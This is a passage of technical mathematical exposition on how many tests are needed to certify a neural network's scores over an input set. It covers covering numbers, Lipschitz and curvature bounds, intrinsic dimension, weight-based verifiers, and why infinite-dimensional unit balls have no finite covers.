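Bachoc and colleagues prove a result of this form. If we reverse the sign so that the program looks for the smallest score instead of the largest value, their count is proportional to the integral of 1/(g(x) − m + ε)^d, where m is the smallest score. Setting ε just below m gives approximately the formula above. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor and by constants that can be large in high dimensions. The question had been open since 1991 for functions of more than one variable.

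A simple algorithm achieves the upper bound. It divides the input set into cells and tests the centre of each. It then repeatedly splits the cell where the bound allows the worst value, which concentrates the tests where margins are small. Adaptive testing helps because the results differ from place to place. But the lower bound applies even to a program that is given the exact function and only has to prove the result, provided the L it must assume is strictly larger than the true L.

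To see how much this can reduce the count, suppose the score is m at one input p and rises with distance from p at half the maximum rate, L/2. One ball of radius m/L covers the immediate surroundings of p. Beyond it, balls of radius ρ/2 are safe in the shell of inputs between ρ and 2ρ from p, and fewer than 4^d of them cover the shell. Each shell is twice the size of the last, so the shells soon reach the edge of the cube. Halving m adds only one shell, whereas if the score were constant, it would multiply the count by about 2^d. With d = 10, halving m ten times multiplies the count for the constant score by roughly 10³⁰, but adds only about ten million balls for the score that rises away from p. The factor of 4^d remains, so this approach helps with small margins but not with a large number of pixels.

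### Bounded curvature

A test ball treats the score as roughly constant around the tested input. If the tester can also obtain the gradient there, a linear approximation is more accurate. Let β be a number such that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs, with the change in the gradient measured in the matching dual norm. Then

|g(x) − g(c) − ∇g(c) · (x − c)| ≤ (β/2) · d(x, c)².

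The error of the constant approximation can be as large as L · d(x, c), which shrinks more slowly as x approaches c.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, turn this into a bound on covers. They take a ball of inputs of radius ε and ask how many convex pieces it takes to approximate the margin by one linear function per piece, with an error of at most τεL. Pieces of radius √(2τεL/β) are small enough, and the packing bound then gives at most

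(1 + √(2βε/(τL)))^d

of them. With constants instead of linear functions, the pieces could have a radius of only τε, and the same packing bound would give (1 + 2/τ)^d. As the tolerance τ shrinks, the first count grows like (1/τ)^(d/2) and the second like (1/τ)^d.

A tester can declare a ball clear if the linear approximation stays above its maximum error, βr²/2, throughout the ball. When the smallest score is m, this test is guaranteed to succeed if r is below √(m/β), while ordinary test balls need r below m/L. Suppose L = 4, β = 4 and m = 0.01. Ordinary balls need a radius below 0.0025, or 201 values per coordinate, while the linear version needs a radius below 0.05, or 11 values. In ten dimensions, this reduces the number of balls from about 10²³ to about 2.6 × 10¹⁰.

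The bump argument still applies, but the bumps are wider. A dip of depth m must now have a width on the order of √(m/β), so it can fit into a gap of that size. At 784 pixels, even 11 values per coordinate would give a larger count than the one in the table.

ReLU networks do not satisfy the assumption, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β exists. Troxell and colleagues instead sample gradients inside the ball, round them to a grid and count the distinct values. They use the count as a measure of how complicated the network is locally, but it proves nothing about the points between samples.

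### Inputs that fill fewer dimensions

Most points in the cube of images look like static. If the inputs of interest lie on a k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional cube, k replaces d in the exponent. Suppose a map from the k-dimensional unit cube produces every input of interest and stretches distances by at most a factor of A. The map turns a net of radius r/A in the k-dimensional cube into a net of radius r on the surface, so the covering number is at most ⌈A/(2r)⌉^k.

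Researchers call k the *intrinsic dimension* of the data and estimate it from samples. A common approach uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^k, so when k is large the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest. Under a simple random model, the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/k, and the TWO-NN estimator uses this ratio to estimate k.

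Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, applied TWO-NN and four estimators that combine distances with angles to two classes from each of three image collections. They also cite earlier maximum-likelihood estimates for the whole collections:

| Collection | Huang and colleagues | Earlier maximum-likelihood range |
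|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits 3 and 7) | 12 to 20 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (birds and cats) | 16 to 34 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (koalas and butterflies) | 21 to 59 | 26 to 43 |

All of these estimates are tiny compared with the number of pixels. Methods based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, give much larger values. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the older maximum-likelihood values as severe underestimates. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), estimates for the digit 1 from eight methods ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

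The survey also includes a set of 698 pictures of one sculpted face, which varies in two camera directions and one lighting direction, so k is thought to be 3. Seven of the eight methods gave estimates between 3.5 and 10.1, and the other gave 25.7. Huang and colleagues found that normalising the contrast of each koala picture raised one estimate from 45 to 70. In a simulation where the true dimension was 70, differences in scale between samples, similar to differences in brightness, lowered a leading method's estimate to 22.8, and their correction raised it to 66.7.

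These disagreements are decisive for a tester. With A = 1 and r = 0.1, a 7-dimensional set needs at most 78,125 balls, a 20-dimensional set at most about 10¹⁴, and a 152-dimensional set at most about 10¹⁰⁶. A stretching factor of 1 is also optimistic. With A = 10, the bound for the 20-dimensional set rises to about 10³⁴. The tester also lacks a description of the surface, which is needed to compute a net.

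Perturbed inputs cause a further problem because they leave the surface. On average, only about 2.6 per cent of the squared length of a random change to all 784 pixels lies along a 20-dimensional surface. Adversarial attacks can also move inputs off the surface. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) lists detecting adversarial examples among the uses of local dimension estimates, which suggests that the surroundings of attacked images often differ from those of ordinary ones.

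If the guarantee must cover every image within ε of the surface, the input set has all d dimensions again. If the test balls have a radius r larger than ε, a net on the surface with radius r − ε is enough, because every image within ε of the surface is then within r of a tested point. The exponent stays at k. If r is smaller than ε, the set contains d-dimensional balls of radius ε, so by the volume bound it needs at least (ε/r)^d test balls. With r = ε/2 and 784 pixels, that is at least 2⁷⁸⁴ test balls.

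### Methods that read the weights

The lower bound on the number of tests assumes that the tester sees only scores. Two models that agree on every test but differ in a region the tests don't cover must have different weights or architectures, so a method that examines the network itself can tell them apart.

The simplest case is a linear score, g(x) = w · x + b, on the cube [0,1]⁷⁸⁴. The score is lowest for the image with a 1 wherever the weight is negative and a 0 everywhere else, so its minimum is b plus the sum of the negative weights. We can compute this in one pass through the 784 weights, without checking a cover of up to 5⁷⁸⁴ balls.

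Another example comes from a family of networks that Troxell and colleagues designed to be difficult for verifiers, the programs that try to prove such properties. The networks contain pairs of units whose inputs are γ + w · (x − x₀) and γ − w · (x − x₀). The two add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. This one-line proof covers every x, in any number of dimensions.

A general ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, and the on–off pattern of its units determines the region. A hidden layer of 100 units has at most 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, however many pixels the image has. For a network with ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) bound the number of regions by a quantity of order n^((ℓ−1)d) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A program can go through the regions and solve a linear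 problem in each. The input dimension d appears in the exponent again, but the margin and the Lipschitz constant no longer affect the count.

These methods also face hardness results. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, on any input set that contains an open set. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. For a fixed number of inputs d, the enumeration takes polynomial time, but the exponent of n grows with d. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d, so under a standard conjecture no algorithm can keep the exponent fixed as d increases.

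They also concluded that enumerating all the regions is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, so enumeration may still be optimal, but this argument no longer shows that it is. The coNP-hardness result never needed the hypothesis. The new algorithm is of no immediate use to verifiers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

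Hardness results describe the worst networks, and verifiers often do well on others. Troxell and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on small boxes of inputs to polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a power. It certified all five boxes with both 50 and 300 inputs, taking an average of 9.1 seconds per box with 50 and 8.4 seconds with 300. A method that relied on test balls would have been infeasible with the extra 250 dimensions. The verifier did worse when the boxes were closer to the decision boundary. When the gap to the nearest known boundary point shrank from 0.005 to 0.0001, it certified only one of five boxes within the 300-second limit.

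α,β-CROWN works partly by building a finite cover. It splits the box into pieces and uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the margin over each piece, then splits only the pieces where the bound is not yet positive. A piece can be very large if the calculated bound is good there. When the bound is poor, the splitting can go on for a long time even if the proof is short. On the networks with paired units, for which one line of algebra is enough, the verifier PyRAT certified all 14 cases and another, Marabou, certified two within its ten-minute limit.

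## Why no finite set of small balls covers an infinite-dimensional ball

A cover of 5⁷⁸⁴ balls is far too large to test, but it is finite. When the inputs are functions, such as sound signals or permeability fields, there may be no finite cover, even if the tester considers only inputs of limited size. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) gives the underlying theorem, which goes back to Frigyes Riesz, that the closed unit ball of a normed space is compact if and only if the space is finite-dimensional. A normed space is a vector space in which every vector x has a length ‖x‖ and the distance between x and y is ‖x − y‖. Its closed unit ball is the set of all vectors of length at most 1.

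The finite-dimensional half follows from the Heine–Borel theorem. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the theorem extends from the Euclidean norm to every other norm.

### Riesz's lemma

For the other half, we need infinitely many points in the unit ball that are all at least some fixed distance apart. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 would work, but a general norm, such as the largest gap between two curves, doesn't define angles. Riesz's lemma provides a substitute. If Y is a closed subspace that is not the whole space (a plane through the origin, for example), then for every ε > 0 there is a vector x of length 1 whose distance from every point of Y is at least 1 − ε.

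To prove this, pick any x₀ outside Y and let D be its distance from Y. D is positive, because otherwise points of Y would come arbitrarily close to x₀, and x₀ would belong to Y. Next, choose a point y₀ in Y that is almost as close to x₀ as possible, so that ‖x₀ − y₀‖ ≤ (1 + ε) · D. Now rescale the difference to length 1:

x = (x₀ − y₀) / ‖x₀ − y₀‖.

For any y in Y,

‖x − y‖ = ‖x₀ − (y₀ + ‖x₀ − y₀‖ · y)‖ / ‖x₀ − y₀‖ ≥ D / ((1 + ε) · D) ≥ 1 − ε.

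The first inequality holds because the vector in brackets belongs to Y, so x₀ is at least D away from it. Mathlib, the mathematical library for the proof language Lean, contains a computer-checked version of this lemma in *analysis.normed_space.riesz_lemma*.

We prove the theorem by applying the lemma repeatedly. We start with any unit vector x₁. Its multiples form a closed subspace, so the lemma with ε = 1/2 gives a unit vector x₂ at least 1/2 away from all of them. We then apply the lemma to the subspace spanned by x₁ and x₂ to get x₃, and keep adding vectors this way. In d dimensions the process stops after d vectors because they span the whole space, but in infinitely many dimensions it gives an infinite sequence of unit vectors, any two of which are at least 1/2 apart. A ball of radius less than 1/4 contains at most one of them, so finitely many such balls cannot cover the unit ball.

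*The random Riesz's lemma in random normed modules* (Yang and Guo, 2026) proves a counterpart of Riesz's lemma for spaces in which the length of a vector is a random variable.

The sequence is easier to picture in a *Hilbert space*, a complete normed space whose length comes from an inner product ⟨x, y⟩, so that vectors can be orthogonal. For one-second sound signals, we can take the inner product to be the average of x(t) · y(t) over the second. The length of a signal is then its root-mean-square value. The pure tones √2 · sin(2πnt), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. By Pythagoras, any two of them satisfy

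‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = 1 + 1 = 2,

so they are √2 apart. A tone of 440 hertz is as far from one of 441 hertz as from one of 4,400. Lammert (2026), in *Notes on completely positive maps and continuous-time Markovian CP evolution*, uses such vectors to show that a cover by open balls of radius 1/√2 has no finite subcover, since no ball of that size contains two of them.

The volume comparison that gave the counts in finite dimensions cannot be used in infinite dimensions. *Forelli–Rudin Type Operators in Infinite Dimensions, I* (2026) points out that every open ball in an infinite-dimensional normed space contains infinitely many non-overlapping open balls of equal radius. In the space of sound signals, balls of radius 0.41 around the points 0.58 · eₙ all fit inside the unit ball without overlapping. If they all had the same positive volume, the unit ball would have infinite volume.

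### A model that passes every test

Suppose a tester runs a model on N inputs x₁, …, x_N from the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. These inputs span at most N dimensions, so some unit vector e is orthogonal to all of them, and

‖xᵢ − e‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + 1 ≥ 1.

Every test is therefore at least 1 away from e. Now let the score be

g(x) = 1/2 − max(0, 1 − ‖x − e‖).

This score has Lipschitz constant 1, because moving x changes its distance to e by at most the length of the move. The score equals 1/2 at every tested input and −1/2 at e. A tester who knows that L = 1 sees N passes with margin 1/2, the same results that a model scoring 1/2 everywhere would produce.

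In finite dimensions, knowing L rules out such a dip after enough tests. On the unit square with L = 4 and margins of 0.5, 25 tests were enough. In infinite dimensions, no finite number is enough, because even if the tester adds e to the list, there is another direction orthogonal to all N + 1 inputs. As before, choosing the tests adaptively or at random doesn't help.

Knowing that the score is smooth doesn't help. The score 1/2 − ⟨x, e⟩² has bounded curvature, but it also equals 1/2 at every test and −1/2 at e. Its gradient is zero at every test, so a tester who measured gradients as well would still find nothing wrong.

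Examining the model's weights can still work, as it did for a linear score on the cube of images. The linear score b + ⟨w, x⟩ has minimum b − ‖w‖ on the unit ball in any number of dimensions.

Even if every input passes, the margins may have no positive lower bound. For the orthogonal tones eₙ, let the score be 1/n + ‖x − eₙ‖ wherever that is below 1/2 for some n, and 1/2 everywhere else. This score has Lipschitz constant 1 and is positive on the whole unit ball, but it is at most 1/n at eₙ. Adding the missing endpoint solved the problem of shrinking margins on the open interval (0, 1), but the closed unit ball has no missing points.

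### The radius at which a finite cover becomes possible

The sequence from Riesz's lemma shows that finitely many balls of radius below 1/4 cannot cover the unit ball, and the orthogonal tones show the same for open balls of radius 1/√2. The exact threshold is 1, since finitely many balls of any smaller radius fail to cover the unit ball in every infinite-dimensional normed space, while a single closed ball of radius 1 covers it.

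Any finite set of centres spans a finite-dimensional subspace Y. Closed, bounded subsets of Y are compact, so any x₀ outside Y has a nearest point y₀ in Y. The proof of Riesz's lemma then works with ε = 0 and gives a unit vector e at a distance of at least 1 from every centre. If all the balls have a radius below 1, none of them contains e. The radius condition is necessary, because a single closed ball of radius 1 around the origin covers the unit ball.

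The measure of non-compactness of the unit ball is therefore 1. Kazimierz Kuratowski introduced the first such measure in 1930, according to Chen and Cheng's *On countable determination of the Kuratowski measure of noncompactness* (2021). His version uses sets of limited diameter instead of balls and gives the unit ball the value 2. The version with balls, which Chen and Cheng call the Hausdorff measure, is the one that fits test balls.

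In finite dimensions, the number of balls grows gradually as the radius falls below 1. The volume bound (1/ε)^d gives these minimum numbers for covering a unit ball:

| Radius | 10 dimensions | 784 dimensions | 1,000,000 dimensions | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | about 2,600 | about 10⁴³⁶⁵ | no finite number |
| 0.9 | 3 | about 10³⁶ | about 10⁴⁵⁷⁵⁷ | no finite number |
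| 0.5 | 1,024 | about 10²³⁶ | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | no finite number |

The same argument applies to balls of different sizes. Some unit vector is at least 1 away from every centre, so any finite cover of the unit ball must include a ball of radius 1 or more. A tester therefore needs at least one test with a margin above L. If L = 1 and a test at the origin scores 1.2, that test alone proves that every input in the unit ball scores at least 0.2, even though the ball is not compact.

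Without such a test, uneven margins don't make a finite cover possible. Suppose the score is 0.1 + ‖x‖/2 and the tester knows that L = 1. The radii of the test balls then rise from 0.1 at the origin to 0.6 at the edge. In ten dimensions the tester could cover the ball in shells, but in infinitely many dimensions no finite selection of these test balls covers it.

For other sets of functions, the threshold depends on how abruptly the functions can change. *An Arzelà-Ascoli theorem for the Hausdorff measure of noncompactness* (Berckmoes, 2013) gives an exact formula for bounded sets of continuous functions on a closed interval, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their curves. The measure of non-compactness is J/2, where J is the limit, as δ shrinks to zero, of the largest change that any function in the set makes between two points less than δ apart.

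Suppose every function in the set is within α of one of finitely many continuous centres. Because there are finitely many centres, they all change very little over short enough distances. Each function can change by at most 2α more than its centre does, so J is at most 2α, and α is therefore at least J/2.

Functions with values between −1 and 1 can swing from one extreme to the other over any distance, however short, so J = 2 and the threshold is 1. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1/2, and a ball of that radius around the constant function 1/2 contains the whole set, like the ball around the mid-grey image. If we add any continuous disturbance of size up to η to bounded signals with slope at most K, then J = 2η, so finitely many balls can cover the resulting set at any radius above η but not at any radius below it.

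### Testing on a grid

Computers receive only finite lists of numbers. If the guarantee applies to only one fixed grid, a finite cover exists, and the difficulty is again the number of balls required.

But each grid is a separate covering problem, and the covers grow without limit as the grid becomes finer. For a permeability field with values between 0 and 1, balls of radius 0.1 in the largest-difference distance give:

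| Grid | Values | Balls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 100 | about 10⁷⁰ |
| 100 by 100 | 10,000 | about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ |
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷⁰ |

Every row is finite, but no fixed number of tests is enough for all grids.

A guarantee obtained by covering the inputs on one grid may weaken when it is extended to the underlying functions. Suppose every input on the grid scores at least s, and replacing any function in the input set with its grid values changes the score by at most η. Then every function in the set scores at least s − η. This bound is positive only if η is below s, and on a whole ball of functions η may stay large however fine the grid is.

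If the tone sin(2π · 8,000 · t), which has a frequency of 8,000 hertz, is recorded at 16,000 samples per second starting at t = 0, every sample is zero and the recording is identical to silence. The average of the squared signal is 1/2 for the tone and 0 for silence. A program given only the samples must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 1/4 for one of them. Doubling the sampling rate distinguishes this tone from silence, but not a tone at 16,000 hertz. Knowing a Lipschitz constant doesn't prevent the error, since the average of the square has a Lipschitz constant of 2 on signals between −1 and 1, in the largest-gap distance.

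This is why the usual definition of consistency for neural operators concerns compact sets. *Neural Operator* (2021) defines an architecture as *discretisation-invariant* if, for every compact set of input functions, the largest error from using grid values tends to zero as the grid becomes finer. Even a simple average of squares would fail this condition on the whole unit ball, as the tones show.

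*Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) reports measurements that show the same dependence on frequency. The error for slowly varying inputs fell steadily as the grid became finer. The error for rapidly oscillating inputs stayed roughly constant over several coarse grids and fell only once the grid could resolve the oscillations.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how accurate trained operators remain on finer grids. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* argues that the error on finer grids can be made as small as desired, given a sufficiently expressive operator and near-optimal training at a high enough resolution. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested Fourier neural operators, a common type,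 at resolutions they had not been trained on. The loss varied up to tenfold between resolutions for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and twofold for Burgers' equation, but hardly at all for Darcy flow. Errors also appeared when only the grid changed and the range of frequencies in the data stayed fixed. Adding a small amount of high-resolution training data helped considerably. The theory requires conditions that ordinary training may not meet, so these results don't contradict it.

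Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that some condition of this kind is necessary. They study the output grid. In their example, the learner sees each input function in full but each output only at the points of a coarse grid. One training example is enough to predict the outputs at those points perfectly. On a grid m times finer, however, every learning method can have a mean squared error of at least

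(a²/4) · (1 − 1/m),

where a is a lower bound on the size of the input function's values. For a = 1 and m = 4, this is about 0.19, however many training examples there are. The proof resembles the argument about the narrow dip: many operators agree on the coarse grid and differ between its points. A Hölder condition on the outputs, with a known constant, limits those differences and restores a guarantee.

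Depending on the norm, a ball of fixed radius can also allow different changes on different grids. Under the ordinary Euclidean distance, raising every value by 0.01 moves a 100 by 100 field by 1 but a 1,000 by 1,000 field by 10. A ball of radius 1 therefore allows a uniform change of 0.01 on the coarse grid and only 0.001 on the fine one. The root-mean-square distance divides the Euclidean distance by the square root of the number of values, so a uniform change of 0.01 is a distance of 0.01 on both grids.

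In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) provide data showing that larger images can be easier or harder to attack depending on the norm used. They shrank the same photographs to several sizes, trained separate classifiers for each size, and looked for the smallest changes that flipped the label. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for 90 per cent of attacks to succeed on the most robust classifier fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for a collection of AI-generated images. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the Euclidean distance needed rose by factors of about 2.7 and 1.3, respectively.

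Even with a consistent norm, the Lipschitz constant L may grow with the grid. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard image classifiers before training, the loss's rate of change in the maximum-pixel distance grows like the square root of the number of inputs. If the score behaved the same way, going from a 100 by 100 grid to a 1,000 by 1,000 grid would multiply L by 10. With the same margin, the radius would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the cover would need 50 values per coordinate instead of 5. The paper's experiments suggest that a form of regularisation during training largely removes the dependence on image size, so this growth may be avoidable.

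### Unbounded sets

The real line also has no finite cover by balls of a fixed radius, but there the cause is its length, and a tester can fix this by restricting the inputs to a bounded region. The measure of non-compactness separates the two cases:

| Space | Measure for the whole space | Measure for a ball of radius R |
|---|---|---|
| finite-dimensional | infinite | 0 |
| infinite-dimensional | infinite | R |

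Bounding the inputs is often a mild restriction in practice, because sensors have a limited range. But when the inputs are functions, a limit on loudness or permeability still leaves infinitely many independent directions in which they can vary. Reducing the bound R from 1 to 0.01 lowers the threshold radius to 0.01, but finitely many balls of smaller radius still cannot cover the set.

The same problem affects local robustness, where a tester wants to show that every signal within ε of one recording passes. In finite dimensions, if the margin at the recording is too small, the tester can cover the neighbourhood with extra tests, provided all the signals in it pass with some margin to spare. In infinitely many dimensions, no finite number of extra tests completes the cover unless one of them has a margin above L · ε. A finite cover by smaller balls requires a limit on the directions in which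 signals can vary, such as a smoothness condition, or a weaker topology in which closed, bounded sets are compact, like the one Lammert uses for quantum operations.

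## Restrictions that make infinite-dimensional inputs coverable

Finite covers become possible again once there is a limit on how fast the input functions can change. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a bounded set of continuous functions on a closed interval is totally bounded if and only if it is *equicontinuous*. The distance between two functions here is the largest gap between their curves. Equicontinuity means that for every tolerance η there is a single distance δ such that no function in the set changes by more than η between two points less than δ apart. This is the case J = 0 in Berckmoes's formula. A bounded, equicontinuous set that also contains the limits of its convergent sequences is compact.

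Functions with slopes between −1 and 1 are equicontinuous, because δ = η works for all of them, but the pure tones are not, because they can oscillate arbitrarily fast.

### Counting balls of functions

Suppose a model's input is a steering wheel's angle, recorded over one second. The wheel starts at 0 and turns at a speed of at most 1, so each input is a function f on [0, 1] with f(0) = 0 and Lipschitz constant at most 1. We can count exactly how many balls of radius ε = 1/n it takes to cover this set.

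Divide the second into n pieces of length ε. Take as centres the functions that stay at 0 during the first piece and then rise or fall at full speed during each later piece. The n − 1 choices between rising and falling give 2ⁿ⁻¹ centres. To find a centre close to a given f, work from left to right. In each later piece, the centre rises if f ends the piece at or above the centre's starting value, and falls otherwise. If the two were within ε of each other at the start of the piece, f ends it at most 2ε from the centre's starting value, and the centre has moved ε in the same direction, so they are still within ε. They also stay within ε during the piece, because f never changes faster than the centre does, so the difference between them either never increases or never decreases.

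Fewer balls are not enough. Divide the second into n − 1 equal pieces instead, which makes each slightly longer than ε, and take the functions that rise or fall at full speed in every piece. Two of these functions are more than 2ε apart at the end of the first piece where they differ, so no ball of radius ε contains both. The covering number is therefore exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹:

| Radius | Balls |
|---|---|
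| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 512 |
| 0.05 | 524,288 |
| 0.01 | 2⁹⁹, about 6 × 10²⁹ |

If L = 1 and the model scores above 0.1 at all 512 centres, it is guaranteed to pass on every possible steering record. The ten-dimensional cube needed nearly ten million tests at the same radius. But the count for functions grows much faster as the radius shrinks. Halving the radius multiplies the count for the cube by about 2¹⁰, while it roughly squares the count for steering records.

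The limit on the slope matters just as much, because with a maximum slope of K the exponent becomes roughly K/ε. A 440-hertz tone of amplitude 1 has slopes of up to 2,765 per second. Covering the set of one-second signals that start at 0 and change no faster than that takes about 10⁸³²² balls of radius 0.1.

Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov worked out counts of this kind around 1960. *Active Regression for Single-Index Models with Unknown Link Functions* (2026) uses the standard result that the metric entropy of 1-Lipschitz functions on an interval is at most of order 1/ε. *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) adapts Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's argument to functions on a connected compact region of any finite dimension. The proof cuts the region into small cubes and approximates each function by a constant on each cube. The constants on neighbouring cubes can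 differ only slightly, so each new cube adds a limited number of choices, and the logarithm of the count is proportional to the number of cubes.

### Functions with jumps

A permeability field may jump where one kind of rock meets another, and a set of functions with jumps at arbitrary places is not equicontinuous. An example is the set of functions on [0, 1] that equal 0 before some point a and 1 from a onwards. In the largest-gap distance, any two of them are 1 apart, so finitely many balls of radius below 1/2 cannot cover the set. If the distance is the average gap instead, the functions that jump at a and b are |a − b| apart. Distances in the set then match those in the interval [0, 1], so five balls of radius 0.1 cover it.

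*The Kolmogorov-Riesz compactness theorem* (2009) gives the general condition for distances based on averages, such as the average gap or the root-mean-square gap. A set of functions is totally bounded if and only if the set is bounded, almost all of every function's size lies within one fixed region, and a small enough shift changes every function by only a little. The step functions meet the last requirement, since shifting a jump by 0.01 creates an average gap of 0.01. Pure tones still fail it, because a shift of half a period turns a tone upside down.

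Functions of *bounded variation*, whose total rise and fall has a fixed limit, form a larger set that includes functions with jumps. *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (Dutta, 2018) gives upper and lower estimates of their covering numbers in the average-gap distance. A tester can use such a cover only if the model's score has a Lipschitz constant in the same distance. If the score changes sharply with the exact position of a rock boundary, that constant may be very large.

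### Smoothness and boxes with shrinking sides

Researchers who study neural operators often describe their inputs with a *Sobolev ball* of order s. This is the set of functions that, together with their derivatives up to order s, have mean squares within a fixed bound. On a bounded domain with a reasonably regular boundary, the ball is compact in the root-mean-square distance for every s above zero.

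Writing a function as a sum of waves shows why. Differentiating sin(πnt) multiplies its amplitude by πn, so a bound on the sth derivative limits the amplitude of the nth wave to about 1/(πn)ˢ. With these amplitudes as coordinates, the Sobolev ball is an infinite-dimensional ellipsoid whose axes shrink towards zero (Allard and Bölcskei, 2024, *Entropy of Compact Operators with Applications to Landau-Pollak-Slepian Theory and Sobolev Spaces*).

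A box is easier to count. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Uniform Approximation for Operator Learning on Compact Sets*, give the example of sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which xⱼ lies between 0 and j^(−α) for some α above 1. The distance between two sequences is their largest coordinate difference. With α = 2, the sides of the box are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Counting as for the cube, the jth side needs 1/(2εj²) pieces, rounded up. At ε = 0.01 the first seven sides need 50, 13, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 2 pieces, and every later side is shorter than 0.02 and needs only one. The covering number is the product:

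| Radius | Sides longer than a ball | Balls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 124,800 |
| 0.001 | 22 | about 7 × 10¹⁸ |

The box has infinitely many dimensions, but only finitely many of them affect the number of balls needed at any given radius. If every side had length 1, every coordinate would need at least two pieces at any radius below 1/2, and no finite number of balls would cover the box. In Euclidean distance, the sides must shrink faster, so that the sum of their squares is finite.

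Liu and Shen give a bound for general sets. If a set lies within distance R of the origin and within η of some n-dimensional subspace, then at most

(1 + 2(R + η)/δ)ⁿ

balls of radius η + δ cover it. The proof covers the relevant part of the subspace using the packing argument from finite dimensions and then enlarges each ball by η.

### The price in metric entropy

For functions of smoothness s on a d-dimensional domain, Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov found that the metric entropy grows like

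log N(X, ε) ~ (1/ε)^(d/s).

Dividing the domain into cells of width w explains the exponent. Within a cell, a function with s bounded derivatives differs from a suitable polynomial by about wˢ, so an accuracy of ε needs cells of width about ε^(1/s), and there are about (1/ε)^(d/s) of them. The function's behaviour in one cell nearly determines its behaviour in the next, so each cell adds a roughly constant number of bits to the function's description.

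On a three-dimensional domain, dividing the radius by 10 therefore multiplies the metric entropy by 1,000 when s = 1 but only by 10 when s = 3. Dutta notes that the metric entropy roughly indicates how many operations it takes to compute a solution to within ε. Testing takes far more operations, because the number of tests is N rather than log N.

Allard and Bölcskei found the exact constant for Sobolev balls of whole-number order in the root-mean-square distance. Their result applies to functions that vanish at the boundary of the domain. With s = 1, ε = 0.01 and a domain of length, area or volume 1, the leading term gives:

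| Domain | Metric entropy in bits | Balls |
|---|---|---|
| one-dimensional | 46 | about 10¹⁴ |
| two-dimensional | 574 | about 10¹⁷³ |
| three-dimensional | 8,121 | about 10²⁴⁴⁵ |

They also found the next term for most domains with a smooth boundary in three or more dimensions. It is negative and proportional to the domain's surface area. For a spherical domain of volume 1, it reduces the last entropy in the table by about 9 per cent.

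The entropy grows far more slowly for signals restricted to a band of frequencies. Allard and Bölcskei prove that, for long signals, the metric entropy per second is proportional to the bandwidth times log(1/ε) at every radius ε up to 1, which Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov had shown only in the limit of small ε. The covering number therefore grows like a fixed power of 1/ε, as it does in finite dimensions. A second of sound with no frequencies above 8,000 hertz behaves roughly like a point in 16,000 dimensions, so covering a ball of such sounds takes about 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ balls of a tenth the radius.

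### Disturbances that leave the set

A compact set in an infinite-dimensional normed space has an empty interior, so it contains no ball of any size. If it contained one, a smaller closed ball inside it would also be compact, which is impossible by Riesz's theorem. Every input in the set therefore has inputs outside the set arbitrarily close to it.

Adding a vibration of 0.001 · sin(2π · 1,000 · t) to any steering record in the set takes it out of the set. The vibration changes the record by at most 0.001, but its slope reaches 6.3. Measurement noise can have the same effect. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and each has an independent error of up to 0.01, the errors can produce slopes of 20, and faster sampling makes the slopes steeper.

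Larger margins can extend the guarantee to every signal within 0.02 of a steering record. Each of these signals is within 0.12 of one of the 512 centres, so the same 512 tests are enough if every score is above 0.12 and L = 1 is valid for the disturbed signals too. If the margins are below 0.02, no finite number of tests is enough, for the reason given earlier for signals with arbitrary small disturbances.

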